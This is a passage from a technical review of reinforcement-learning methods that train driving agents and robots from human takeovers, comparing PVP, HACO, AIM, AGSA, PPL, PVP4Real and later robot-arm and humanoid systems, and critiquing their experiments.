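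But PVP draws half of each batch from the human buffer, so when takeovers make up only 10% of the stored steps, it samples each takeover step nine times as often as each unaided step. One mistaken override then has about as much influence as nine occasions when the person let the action pass. Sampling equally from both buffers keeps the agent from forgetting rare corrections, including mistaken ones. Similarly, if the person becomes more tolerant, labels from the first few minutes stay in the buffer and continue to influence training.

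The method in *GAINS* learns a range of possible returns for each action instead of one average, and favours actions whose bad outcomes are least severe. In its simulated tests, people decided when to intervene and a program supplied the corrections, which separated the effect of timing from that of skill. The agent succeeded 94% of the time on a box-arranging task, well ahead of RLIF, which also learns from the timing of interventions. But the GAINS method also needs a reward for completing the task.

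### Wheel, gamepad and keyboard

The control device changes what a person demonstrates. Peng and colleagues trained HACO and PVP agents in MetaDrive with three devices, for 40,000 steps each:

| Device | Method | Takeover rate | Violations in training | Violations per test drive | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheel | HACO | 53% | 42 | 1.45 | 0.355 |
| Wheel | PVP | 26% | 12 | 1.54 | 0.808 |
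| Gamepad | HACO | 71% | 55 | 1.97 | 0.0 |
| Gamepad | PVP | 19% | 21 | 1.31 | 0.920 |
| Keyboard | HACO | 48% | 130 | 1.65 | 0.139 |
| Keyboard | PVP | 37% | 76 | 0.90 | 0.857 |

PVP worked with every device, while HACO did poorly with all three and failed completely with the gamepad. Peng and colleagues attribute this failure to extreme inputs. People tend to push a gamepad's stick as far as it will go, so they demonstrate full steering or full acceleration. HACO's preference term can keep raising the values of these actions, and the agent learns to copy them. On a keyboard, each press changes the steering or acceleration by a small amount, so extreme inputs are less common.

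The explanation fits HACO's results, and PVP's success with the gamepad suggests that extreme inputs do little harm when the labels limit the values. But the paper doesn't report how often people pushed the stick to its limit on each device. Limiting the stick's range in software and retraining HACO would test the explanation directly.

Of the devices people used to supervise PVP, the steering wheel led to the fewest safety violations in training but the most in testing, and the keyboard led to the reverse. Supervisors with a wheel may have prevented so many dangerous situations that the agent had little chance to practise near them. The difference could also be chance, since the paper gives no spread for the wheel or gamepad results.

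### Why HACO's scores conflict

HACO had a success rate of 0.83 in MetaDrive in its own paper, but its best MetaDrive score in the PVP paper was 0.355. The setups differed in several ways:

| | HACO paper | PVP paper, wheel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | RLlib | Probably Stable-Baselines3 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 |
| Weight of the preference term | 10 | 1 |
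| Training steps | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Takeover rate | 28% | 53% |
| Success rate | 0.83 | 0.355 |

Both experiments used a steering wheel, so the type of device can't explain the gap by itself. The later experiment also used longer training and reported the best checkpoint, and both should have raised HACO's score.

The settings are a more likely cause. A higher learning rate and smaller batches make each update noisier. A lower preference weight shrinks the proxy values while the intervention cost stays the same, so the cost has more influence on the policy. Training might then push the agent more towards avoiding takeovers and less towards the actions the person preferred. Nobody has tested this, and a different balance could in principle have helped.

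The supervisors may have differed too. When another group ran HACO, it reached 0.82 with practised supervisors and 0.75 with inexperienced ones. This 0.07 difference is much smaller than the 0.475 gap between the two wheel results. The other group's scores suggest that HACO's original score is reproducible and that inexperience alone doesn't explain the lower wheel result.

The published details don't settle the question. Peng and colleagues wrote most of their code with Stable-Baselines3, but they say they obtained results for various baselines from HACO's released code, so it isn't certain which software produced HACO's lower scores. The original settings may also contain a misprint. They list a target entropy of 2.0, but two actions that each range from −1 to 1 can't have an entropy above about 1.39.

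To find the cause, the same people would have to train HACO with both sets of settings, using the same wheel and simulator version. The current results show only that PVP beat one version of HACO, which may not have been the best. With a wheel, PVP's success rate of 0.808 was slightly below HACO's original 0.83.

### Tired supervisors

Peng and colleagues gave PVP a deterministic policy partly because supervisors complained that random actions were tiring to watch and correct. When they built PVP on SAC, which uses a stochastic policy, its success rate in CARLA fell from 0.73 to 0.20, and the person had to drive 12,300 steps instead of 6,600. Supervisors reported that the car oscillated and that it was hard to respond when it suddenly headed for the side of the road.

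This doesn't prove that fatigue caused the drop. SAC and TD3 differ in more than randomness, and the researchers didn't measure tiredness or reaction times. The stochastic version probably ran only once. Making HACO's policy deterministic didn't improve its success rate, so a smoother agent isn't enough to fix every method. Repeating the test with a program as supervisor would help, because a program doesn't get tired. If the stochastic agent still did badly, the learning method would be the main cause.

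The user study asked five college students, aged 20 to 30, to rate each method from 1 to 5:

| Method | Follows my intentions | Learns and performs well | Relaxed to supervise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 3.2 ± 0.9 |
| IWR | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 3.7 ± 0.9 | 4.5 ± 0.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 ± 0.2 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 2.3 ± 0.9 |
| PVP | 4.8 ± 0.5 | 4.8 ± 0.5 | 4.7 ± 0.6 |

In the last column, labelled "stress", a high score means that the person felt relaxed. HACO was the most stressful method, which fits the jittery driving that Peng and colleagues observed. PVP and IWR were about equally relaxing, so the study doesn't show that proxy values make supervision less stressful than weighted copying does.

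Five people are too few for precise comparisons, and it isn't clear how the researchers combined the ratings. Five whole-number answers can't average 3.7 or 4.5, so some averages must include a different number of ratings. The paper doesn't report whether the students knew which method the researchers had designed. The students were similar in age and experience, and their sessions were short, so the study provides little evidence about other kinds of supervisors or a full working day.

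### Poor demonstrations

PVP gives the person's action a value of +1 whether it was good or bad. Peng and colleagues write that their appendix will show that poor human behaviour damages learning, but it contains no experiment with poor demonstrations. It does contain the theorem about undesired actions during training, which covers only shared driving and so can't show what the agent learns from a bad example.

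They suggest penalising bad demonstrations through a cost defined in the training environment. This might work, but the agent would no longer learn from the person alone. EGPO's experiment with weaker expert programs is closer to a test of demonstration quality, though it used a reward and a different takeover rule.

Later measurements suggest that corrections are often poor. For *Q-OIL*, eight people with experience operating robots remotely supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The researchers estimated how many steps the task would still take after the person's action and divided this by the number after the best possible action, so a perfect action scores 1 and worse actions score higher. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections during takeovers 3.16. In 30.1% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from completing the task than before.

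Whether the person's action is better than the robot's matters most for PVP. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections, but PVP would have labelled the person's action +1 and the robot's −1 in all of them.

This probably overstates the problem for driving. Steering around a cone is a familiar task for a person, and the agent's mistake is usually more obvious. The scores also depend on a trained value network that may favour one way of completing the task. The researchers found that people and trained robots sometimes preferred different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, so a person's action could score badly even if it made sense as part of another plan.

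More complicated machines make poor takeovers more likely. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, assumes that human takeovers vary in quality. The paper cites earlier work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the robot's movements change abruptly and its performance decline afterwards.

The quality of a correction can also vary within a single session or a single action. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* handles variation within a session by deciding separately for each state how closely to imitate the person. *BEE* (2026) points out that one setting per state can't express which parts of an action are reliable. For example, a driver might steer correctly around a cone but brake too hard. PVP has the same limitation because it gives steering and acceleration a single label.

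A reward can compensate for some bad corrections. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) combined corrections with an imperfect reward. They tested the method by replacing some of a simulated labeller's corrections with random actions. It still performed well when less than a quarter of the corrections were random, and it could still do much better than the labeller when half were random.

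They also adapted PVP for comparison. In all seven Atari games in their main table, it scored below behaviour cloning trained on the same corrections. But PVP normally learns from live takeovers, where the car executes the person's action and TD learning can connect that action to the next state. Here, the labeller corrected at most 1% of the steps, and did so after the agent had acted, so the agent never saw where the corrected action would have led. The poor result may therefore reflect how few corrections there were and how they reached the agent, rather than their quality.

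### Can a program stand in for a person?

Testing these effects with people is slow, so researchers often use simulated supervisors. *Q-OIL* checked whether such tests predict results with people. Four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The researchers ranked the methods by success rate and repeated the comparison with three kinds of simulated supervisor:

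- One took over at random, about as often as people did.
- One took over when the robot's current action looked worse than an expert's.
- One was more likely to take over when the robot had recently made little progress.

Only the third simulated supervisor gave the same ranking of methods as the people. The second was too favourable to HG-DAgger, and random takeovers favoured a method that adds human corrections to ordinary reinforcement learning. The choice of simulated supervisor can therefore change which method appears best. This matters for several later methods from Peng and colleagues' group, because their tests rely heavily on programs as supervisors.

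The guardians in EGPO and TS2C resemble the second kind of supervisor, since they mostly judge one action at a time. Good results with them are weak evidence that a method will work well with people.

Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be pure luck. But two of the six were versions of the researchers' own method, and both tasks involved a robot arm. The progress-based supervisor was also poor at predicting individual takeovers. On data set aside for testing, it identified 61% of the moments when people were in control, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct.

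The results also depend on the quality of the simulated corrections. When the supervisor was a perfect expert, most methods in *Q-OIL* learned efficiently, and imitation methods were competitive. The methods differed more with weaker experts, so a test with an ideal supervisor can hide the weaknesses that matter most with people. *Q-OIL* tested PVP with simulated supervisors but left it out of the six-method comparison with people, so that comparison doesn't show how well PVP handles human mistakes.

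## Can the human watch less, and do the methods work on real robots?

In the main PVP experiment, the supervisor drove for 24 minutes but had to watch for 67. Three methods from 2025 are meant to make the watching shorter or easier. With the adaptive intervention mechanism (AIM), the agent learns to call for help, so the person can look away between calls. In agent-gated shared autonomy (AGSA), a separate program that learns from the person's ratings decides when to call. Predictive preference learning (PPL) still needs a person watching, but shows them where the car is heading.

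Their designers tested all three only in simulation. Another method from 2025, PVP4Real, kept the person watching and moved PVP onto real robots.

### AIM: a value for needing help

AIM reuses PVP's labels with the signs reversed. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou train a network Q_I(s, a) whose value should be high when a person would override action a. The person's own action gets the label −1 and the agent's action gets +1:

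L = E[(Q_I(s, a_h) + 1)²] + E[f × (Q_I(s, a_n) − 1)²]

PVP labels the action that the agent proposed when the person took over. AIM instead draws a new a_n from the current policy each time it samples a stored takeover. The factor f is 1 if the squared distance between a_n and a_h exceeds a tolerance ε, and 0 otherwise. Near the cone, driving straight keeps its +1 label as long as the agent would still drive straight. Once the agent steers at 0.28 where the person steered at 0.3, f becomes 0 and the label disappears. This avoids PVP's conflicting labels when the agent and the person agree.

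AIM also adds PVP's TD loss so that the agent can ask for help before it gets into trouble. The paper's formula uses the highest value among the next actions. A high value marks a good action in PVP but an action that needs help in AIM, so a state could look dangerous merely because a bad action is possible there. The code may use the agent's own next action instead, since it can't search through every steering angle. Whichever action it uses, removing the TD loss lowered the success rate from 0.82 to 0.57.

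The agent asks the person to take over when Q_I(s, a_n) exceeds a threshold, which the software keeps resetting so that 5% of the states in the agent buffer have values above it. The agent takes back control when its action is within ε of the person's, where ε is the average squared distance between their actions over the human buffer. Q_I is not used to choose driving actions, and the policy learns only by cloning the person's actions, as in HG-DAgger.

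The threshold is relative, so it picks out the most worrying 5% of states however dangerous they are. A beginner in trouble on 20% of its steps might start a call on only about 5% of its steps. Calls can still stop over time, because the buffer keeps the difficult states the agent used to reach. On a simple test road, the agent called near the cones and a roadblock after 2,000 steps. It had stopped calling at the roadblock by 3,000 steps and stopped entirely by 4,000.

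### AGSA: rating the calls

Xue, An and Yan assume that people may react late and drive badly, but give accurate judgements when asked. Each call goes like this:

1. The gating program estimates Q_g(s, 1), the value of calling the person, and Q_g(s, 0), the value of letting the agent drive. It calls if Q_g(s, 1) is higher.
2. The person answers whether the call was justified.
3. The person drives for four steps.
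4. The person answers whether this stretch of driving was better than, worse than or equal to their previous one.

The comparisons train a reward model. If R(σ) is the sum of its rewards over a stretch σ, the predicted probability that the person prefers σ to σ′ is

exp R(σ) / (exp R(σ) + exp R(σ′))

With sums of 1.0 and 0.2, this gives 69%. The gating program then learns Q_g from a reward equal to 0.03 times the reward model's output, plus 1 for a justified call.

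The learning agent's feedback is much simpler, with −1 for its last action before a call and 0 for its other actions. It ignores the person's driving, so it can't learn bad habits from a clumsy rescue. This method is similar to RLIF, which also learns from the timing of takeovers.

In tests on three simulated MuJoCo robots, with programs acting as supervisors, AGSA averaged 94, 118 and 87 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. RLIF averaged 92, 83 and 16. But the simulated ratings came from the simulator's reward and a value function, so these results don't show what AGSA can learn without a reward.

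The MetaDrive test used real people, most of them new to the simulator. Xue, An and Yan added random control delays and speed-ups to imitate remote operation, which probably explains why every method scored badly. AGSA reached a success rate of 0.40 and PVP reached 0.17. Participants rated the concentration they needed at 1.6 out of 5 with AGSA and 4.5 with PVP, and their anxiety at 2.0 with AGSA and 3.5 with PVP.

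The low effort rating is hard to reconcile with the step counts. AGSA involved the person in 7,900 of 20,000 steps. If those steps were all four-step takeovers, the program would have called the person about 2,000 times, or once a second at MetaDrive's usual speed, with two questions each time. The paper doesn't report the number of calls. Frequent calls would be consistent with the reward, because an unjustified call earns 0 for its rating, the same as no call, and only the small preference term discourages false alarms.

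### PPL: showing the person what comes next

Once a second, PPL's software predicts the next ten steps, assuming that the agent repeats its current action, and draws the path on the screen as dots. The dots turn red if the path leads to a collision, so the person can take over before the car is in danger.

When the person takes over early, the car never enters the dangerous states, so the agent sees no examples of what to do there. Cai and colleagues fill this gap with the predicted states. Suppose the agent proposes to drive straight at the cone (steering 0) and the person steers at 0.3. The software stores a preference for 0.3 over 0 in the current state and in each of the next L predicted states. With L = 4, one human step produces five comparisons. PPL therefore applies the correction to predicted states that the car never entered, whereas PVP passes values back through the states it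 visited.

PPL has no value function and no TD learning. It replaces them with a preference loss on the policy itself, plus a cloning loss:

L = −E[log σ(β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃))] − E[log π(a_h | s)]

Here s̃ is a current or predicted state, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is 0.1. If the policy is four times as likely to choose the agent's old action as the person's, the preference part is 0.76. It falls to 0.69 when the two actions are equally likely, and to 0.63 when the person's action is four times as likely as the agent's.

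The preference loss can always fall further as the gap widens, and HACO's preference term had the same problem. Cloning keeps the policy close to what the person did. With a simulated expert, the full method had a success rate of 0.81, which fell to 0.42 without the preference loss and to 0.04 without cloning. Training the policy to copy the person's action in the predicted states, without the comparison, gave a success rate of 0.36.

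### How far ahead should a correction reach?

A correction becomes less reliable the further ahead the software applies it. Steering at 0.3 may still be right 0.4 seconds later, but after a second the car could be almost touching the cone, and the person would brake. But if L is too small, the preference data leaves out many of the states where the agent needs guidance.

Cai and colleagues express the trade-off in a theorem:

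J(π_h) − J(π_n) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

The left side is the return the agent loses compared with the person, and ε is now the training error. δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the agent visits, and a larger L should reduce it. δ_pref measures how much the copied actions differ from what the person and agent would do in the predicted states, and it grows with L.

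The theorem can't be used to choose L. Both δ terms are total variation distances, and taken literally, the distance between a finite set of recorded examples and a continuous distribution is always 1, the maximum, whatever L is. The MetaDrive experiment is more useful, since performance improved as L rose from 2 to 4 and then declined. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000.

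The predictions came from running a copy of the simulator, which no real car has. A simple model of the car's motion that treated all other traffic as stationary did almost as well, with a success rate of 0.78 compared with 0.81.

PPL also beat PVP on two simulated robot-arm tasks where a program acted as the supervisor. When wiping a table, PPL succeeded in 80% of attempts with 200 expert steps, and PVP in 58% with 2,300. On the harder task, fitting a metal ring over a peg, PPL succeeded in 51% of attempts and PVP in 35%, with almost equal amounts of expert control.

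### What the person saves

These are the MetaDrive results compared with PVP. "Attention" is the number of steps on which the supervisor had to watch or drive, using each paper's own count.

| Method and supervisor | All steps | Attention | Supervisor's driving | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIM, program | 7,700 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 0.82 ± 0.06 |
| PVP, same test | 2,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |
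| AGSA, people with delays | 20,000 | 7,900 | Not reported | 0.40 ± 0.02 |
| PVP, same test | 20,000 | 20,000 | Not reported | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
| PPL, people | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,900 | 0.76 ± 0.07 |
| PVP, same test | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,900 | 0.46 ± 0.08 |
| PPL, program | 6,000 | 6,000 | 1,200 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |
| PVP, same test | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.56 ± 0.07 |

AIM's advantage depends on how we count effort. With the same attention budget, it did much better than PVP, but its expert drove almost five times as many steps as PVP's. Time spent waiting to take over also isn't counted as effort. At ten steps a second, AIM's 7,700 steps would take about 13 minutes, and a person would have to stay within reach of the controls throughout. AIM's supervisor was a program that was always ready, and Cai, Peng and Zhou list the lack of human tests as a limitation.

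AIM also did better in MiniGrid, with a success rate of 0.63 against 0.34. It used only 400 expert steps there, but that was twice as many as PVP used.

PPL has the best evidence from people. Five students supervised the experiments, and PPL reduced their driving by about 40% while producing a better driver. The person still has to watch the screen at every step, and the experiments count corrections but don't measure how tiring it is to check the predicted path.

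Comparing results between the pairs is risky. PVP scored 0.62 after 2,000 steps in the AIM paper but 0.56 after 10,000 in the PPL paper, although the same group ran both tests in the same simulator, with experts trained by the same method. The takeover rules differed, and the AIM paper reports each agent's best checkpoint, which may account for some of the gap.

### When the call doesn't come

A person who watches all the time can catch a mistake that the agent doesn't recognise as one. If the robot decides when to call for help and misses a danger, that protection is gone. PVP's safety theorem shows the immediate effect. Suppose the agent chooses a bad action on 5% of steps. A watcher who catches 80% of these lets through bad actions on 1% of steps. If the robot decides when to call and catches only 60%, they get through on 2% of steps, which doubles the part of the theorem's bound that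 depends on missed bad actions.

The missed danger also goes unmarked in the training data. AIM stores the step in the agent buffer with no label, and AGSA gives it a reward of 0, the same as for good driving. If the car then crashes, the agent gets no signal of the crash from either method. In AGSA, the person rates only the calls that the program makes, so the program gets direct feedback on false alarms but only indirect feedback, through the reward model, on dangers it missed.

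A call may also come too late, because someone who has been reading email needs time to look up and work out what is happening. The AIM experiments used a simulated expert, which didn't need that time.

The one relevant test with people offers limited reassurance. AGSA had a training safety cost of 51, against 64 for PVP over the same number of steps, so its gate protected the car at least as well as watchers hampered by delays. But the finished AGSA driver still had a safety cost of 5.78 per test drive. The AIM paper measures how often the agent disagrees with the expert in safety-critical states, which shows the agent's mistakes but not whether it called for help with them. In a direct test, a second person would watch silently and mark every moment when they would have stepped in, and researchers would count how many of those moments passed without a call for help from the agent.

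This problem is smaller in PPL because a person still watches. But PPL's simple motion model would still show a clear path if a stationary car were about to pull out, so a person who has learned to trust the dots might react late.

### PVP4Real: adding cloning to PVP

A real robot brings noisy cameras, control delays and people who walk in front of it. For PVP4Real, Peng, Liu and Zhou kept PVP's value losses and changed the policy's objective, which training minimises:

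L = −E[Q(s, a)] − E[log π(a_h | s)]

The cloning term, which covers takeover steps only, can reduce the oversteering that PVP's unlabelled actions allow if it is strong enough compared with the slope of the values. Suppose that near the cone the values rise in a straight line from −1 at a steering angle of 0 to +1 at 0.3, and keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If the policy's steering follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average would settle at about 0.37. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the cloning term would be too weak to stop the policy from turning the wheel fully.

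Peng, Liu and Zhou first tested PVP4Real in MetaDrive with eight random seeds. The supervisor was a PPO policy that had been trained for 20 million steps and reached its destination in about 80% of drives. It took over according to EGPO's rule. TD3 and PPO learned almost nothing in 40,000 steps. PVP4Real completed more of the task than HACO and Expert Intervention Learning, with less help. Compared with PVP, the researchers claim only that it needed fewer expert interventions, so cloning may have reduced the supervisor's work without improving the final driving policy.

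### Fifteen minutes on a real robot

The researchers then trained a four-wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics and a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot from scratch. Each training session had 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of supervision. With hardware and computing delays, a session took up to 15 minutes.

The delivery robot learned to drive along a 20-metre corridor using only colour and depth images. It failed a trial if it hit something or got stuck. Both robots also learned to follow a person around an empty car park. A standard detector supplied the person's position in the image. The robots failed if they lost the person, came within one metre or fell more than five metres behind.

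Each result comes from 20 trials. The comparison is with behaviour cloning on about 2,000 steps of human driving.

| Test | Failures, PVP4Real | Failures, cloning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor: drive straight | 0 | 15 |
| Corridor: fixed obstacles | 3 | 10 |
| Corridor: walking person | 2 | 11 |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 0 | 8 |
| Coco: follow straight | 0 | 0 |
| Coco: left curve | 4 | 8 |
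| Coco: right curve | 0 | 8 |
| Coco: sudden stop | 3 | 11 |
| Go2: follow straight | 0 | 4 |
| Go2: left curve | 0 | 8 |
| Go2: right curve | 0 | 0 |
| Go2: sharp turn | 0 | 20 |
| Go2: sudden stop | 0 | 4 |

PVP4Real failed 12 times in 260 trials, and cloning failed 107 times. The sharp turn is the most striking result, because the person never demonstrated it in training. The robot trained by cloning lost sight of the person and never recovered. Its training recordings contained few such moments, while PVP4Real's supervisor had corrected the robot when they occurred.

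These results show that learning from takeovers works on slow mobile robots, even from raw images, but not that proxy values are responsible. PVP4Real differs from plain cloning both in using proxy values and in learning from corrections made while the robot drives itself. HG-DAgger learns from such corrections without values, but Peng, Liu and Zhou didn't run it on the robots. They didn't run the original PVP there either, so the contribution of the added cloning term is also unknown.

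Twenty trials are also few for a safety test. A robot that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 20. The paper gives one success rate for each test and doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so it is hard to tell how reliably another 15-minute session would produce an equally good robot.

### Robot arms that rescue themselves

By 2026, researchers were applying takeovers to harder physical tasks. In *UniIntervene* (2026), Deng, Gao and colleagues trained a robot arm on tasks such as inserting a memory module and folding a towel. They built on HIL-SERL, which combines human corrections with a task reward, but used a program for most of the takeovers.

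The program looks for stalled progress. It estimates a value V for each moment, from 0 at the start of a successful attempt to 1 at the end, and calculates

R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

The sum covers the last eight steps, where ΔVᵢ is the change in V at step i and the latest step has the most weight. R rises when progress stays below 0.5% of the task per step. When the program detects a stall, it searches a memory of earlier attempts for a similar situation that ended well, then steers the arm towards the state reached in that attempt.

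The success rate rose from 81% with HIL-SERL to 88%. Each of the five tasks had 20 trials, so the gain is seven more successes in 100, which could be chance. The drop in human control from 34.3% of steps to 14.6% is more convincing. The largest absolute drop was in towel folding, from 49.8% to 24.1%.

A person must still watch for danger. The program detects attempts that are not making progress, while the training procedure relies on a human to take over in unsafe or unfamiliar situations. Deng, Gao and colleagues also warn that a poor value estimate can trigger a rescue too early or too late. Their follow-up, *UniIntervene++*, trains the rescue program alongside the robot's policy instead of beforehand and keeps the human override as a separate safety layer.

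### Humanoids and the first moments of a takeover

A humanoid is much harder to take over than a car. In *ROVE*, a supervisor pauses the robot while an operator in a virtual-reality headset tries to match its posture. The operator then takes control of its body and hands. Even skilled operators often hesitate or pull the hand back at first, and PVP would label all of those movements +1.

ROVE separates this adaptation stage from the useful recovery that follows. The robot loses 1 point for every step and 500 for a failed attempt. It also loses 500 at the end of the adaptation stage, so the steps leading up to the rescue get no credit for it. HABC addresses the same credit problem.

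The value network is then trained to weight the better outcomes in the data more heavily. Suppose half the attempts from one state end with a total of −100 and half with −600. Their average is −350. If the loss counts underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, the value settles at −150, closer to what a good recovery could achieve. The policy learns from all the data, with a marker showing which actions had the largest estimated advantage.

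Over three rounds of practice, successes at erasing a whiteboard rose from 9 to 16 out of 20, and at putting bread in a toaster from 17 to 26 out of 30. On both tasks, HG-DAgger, which copied the hesitation too, did worse than the policy it started from. When the researchers moved the penalty to the start of the takeover and kept the other settings the same, success at the whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three trials.

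### Proxy values or a task reward?

The newer systems use takeovers in quite different ways:

| System | What trains the policy | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PVP4Real | PVP's proxy values and cloning | No |
| AIM | Cloning, with a proxy value that decides when to call | No |
| AGSA | A penalty for the action before a call | No, in the tests with people |
| PPL | Preferences between actions, and cloning | No |
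| UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ | Reinforcement learning with corrections | Yes |
| ROVE | Actions marked by their estimated advantage | Yes |

Only PVP4Real still uses proxy values to choose the robot's actions. AIM keeps the labels and TD learning but uses them to decide when to ask for help. In UniIntervene, "proxy value" means progress towards finishing the task, learned from successes and failures, and does not measure human approval.

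Researchers probably returned to rewards because success is easy to check in some tasks. For example, a simple test can show whether a memory module has clicked into place, and the robot can use the result to correct for a person's bad takeover. Good driving has no equally simple test, so a reward-free method is more useful there. But Peng, Liu and Zhou tested PVP4Real's robots only in a corridor and an empty car park.
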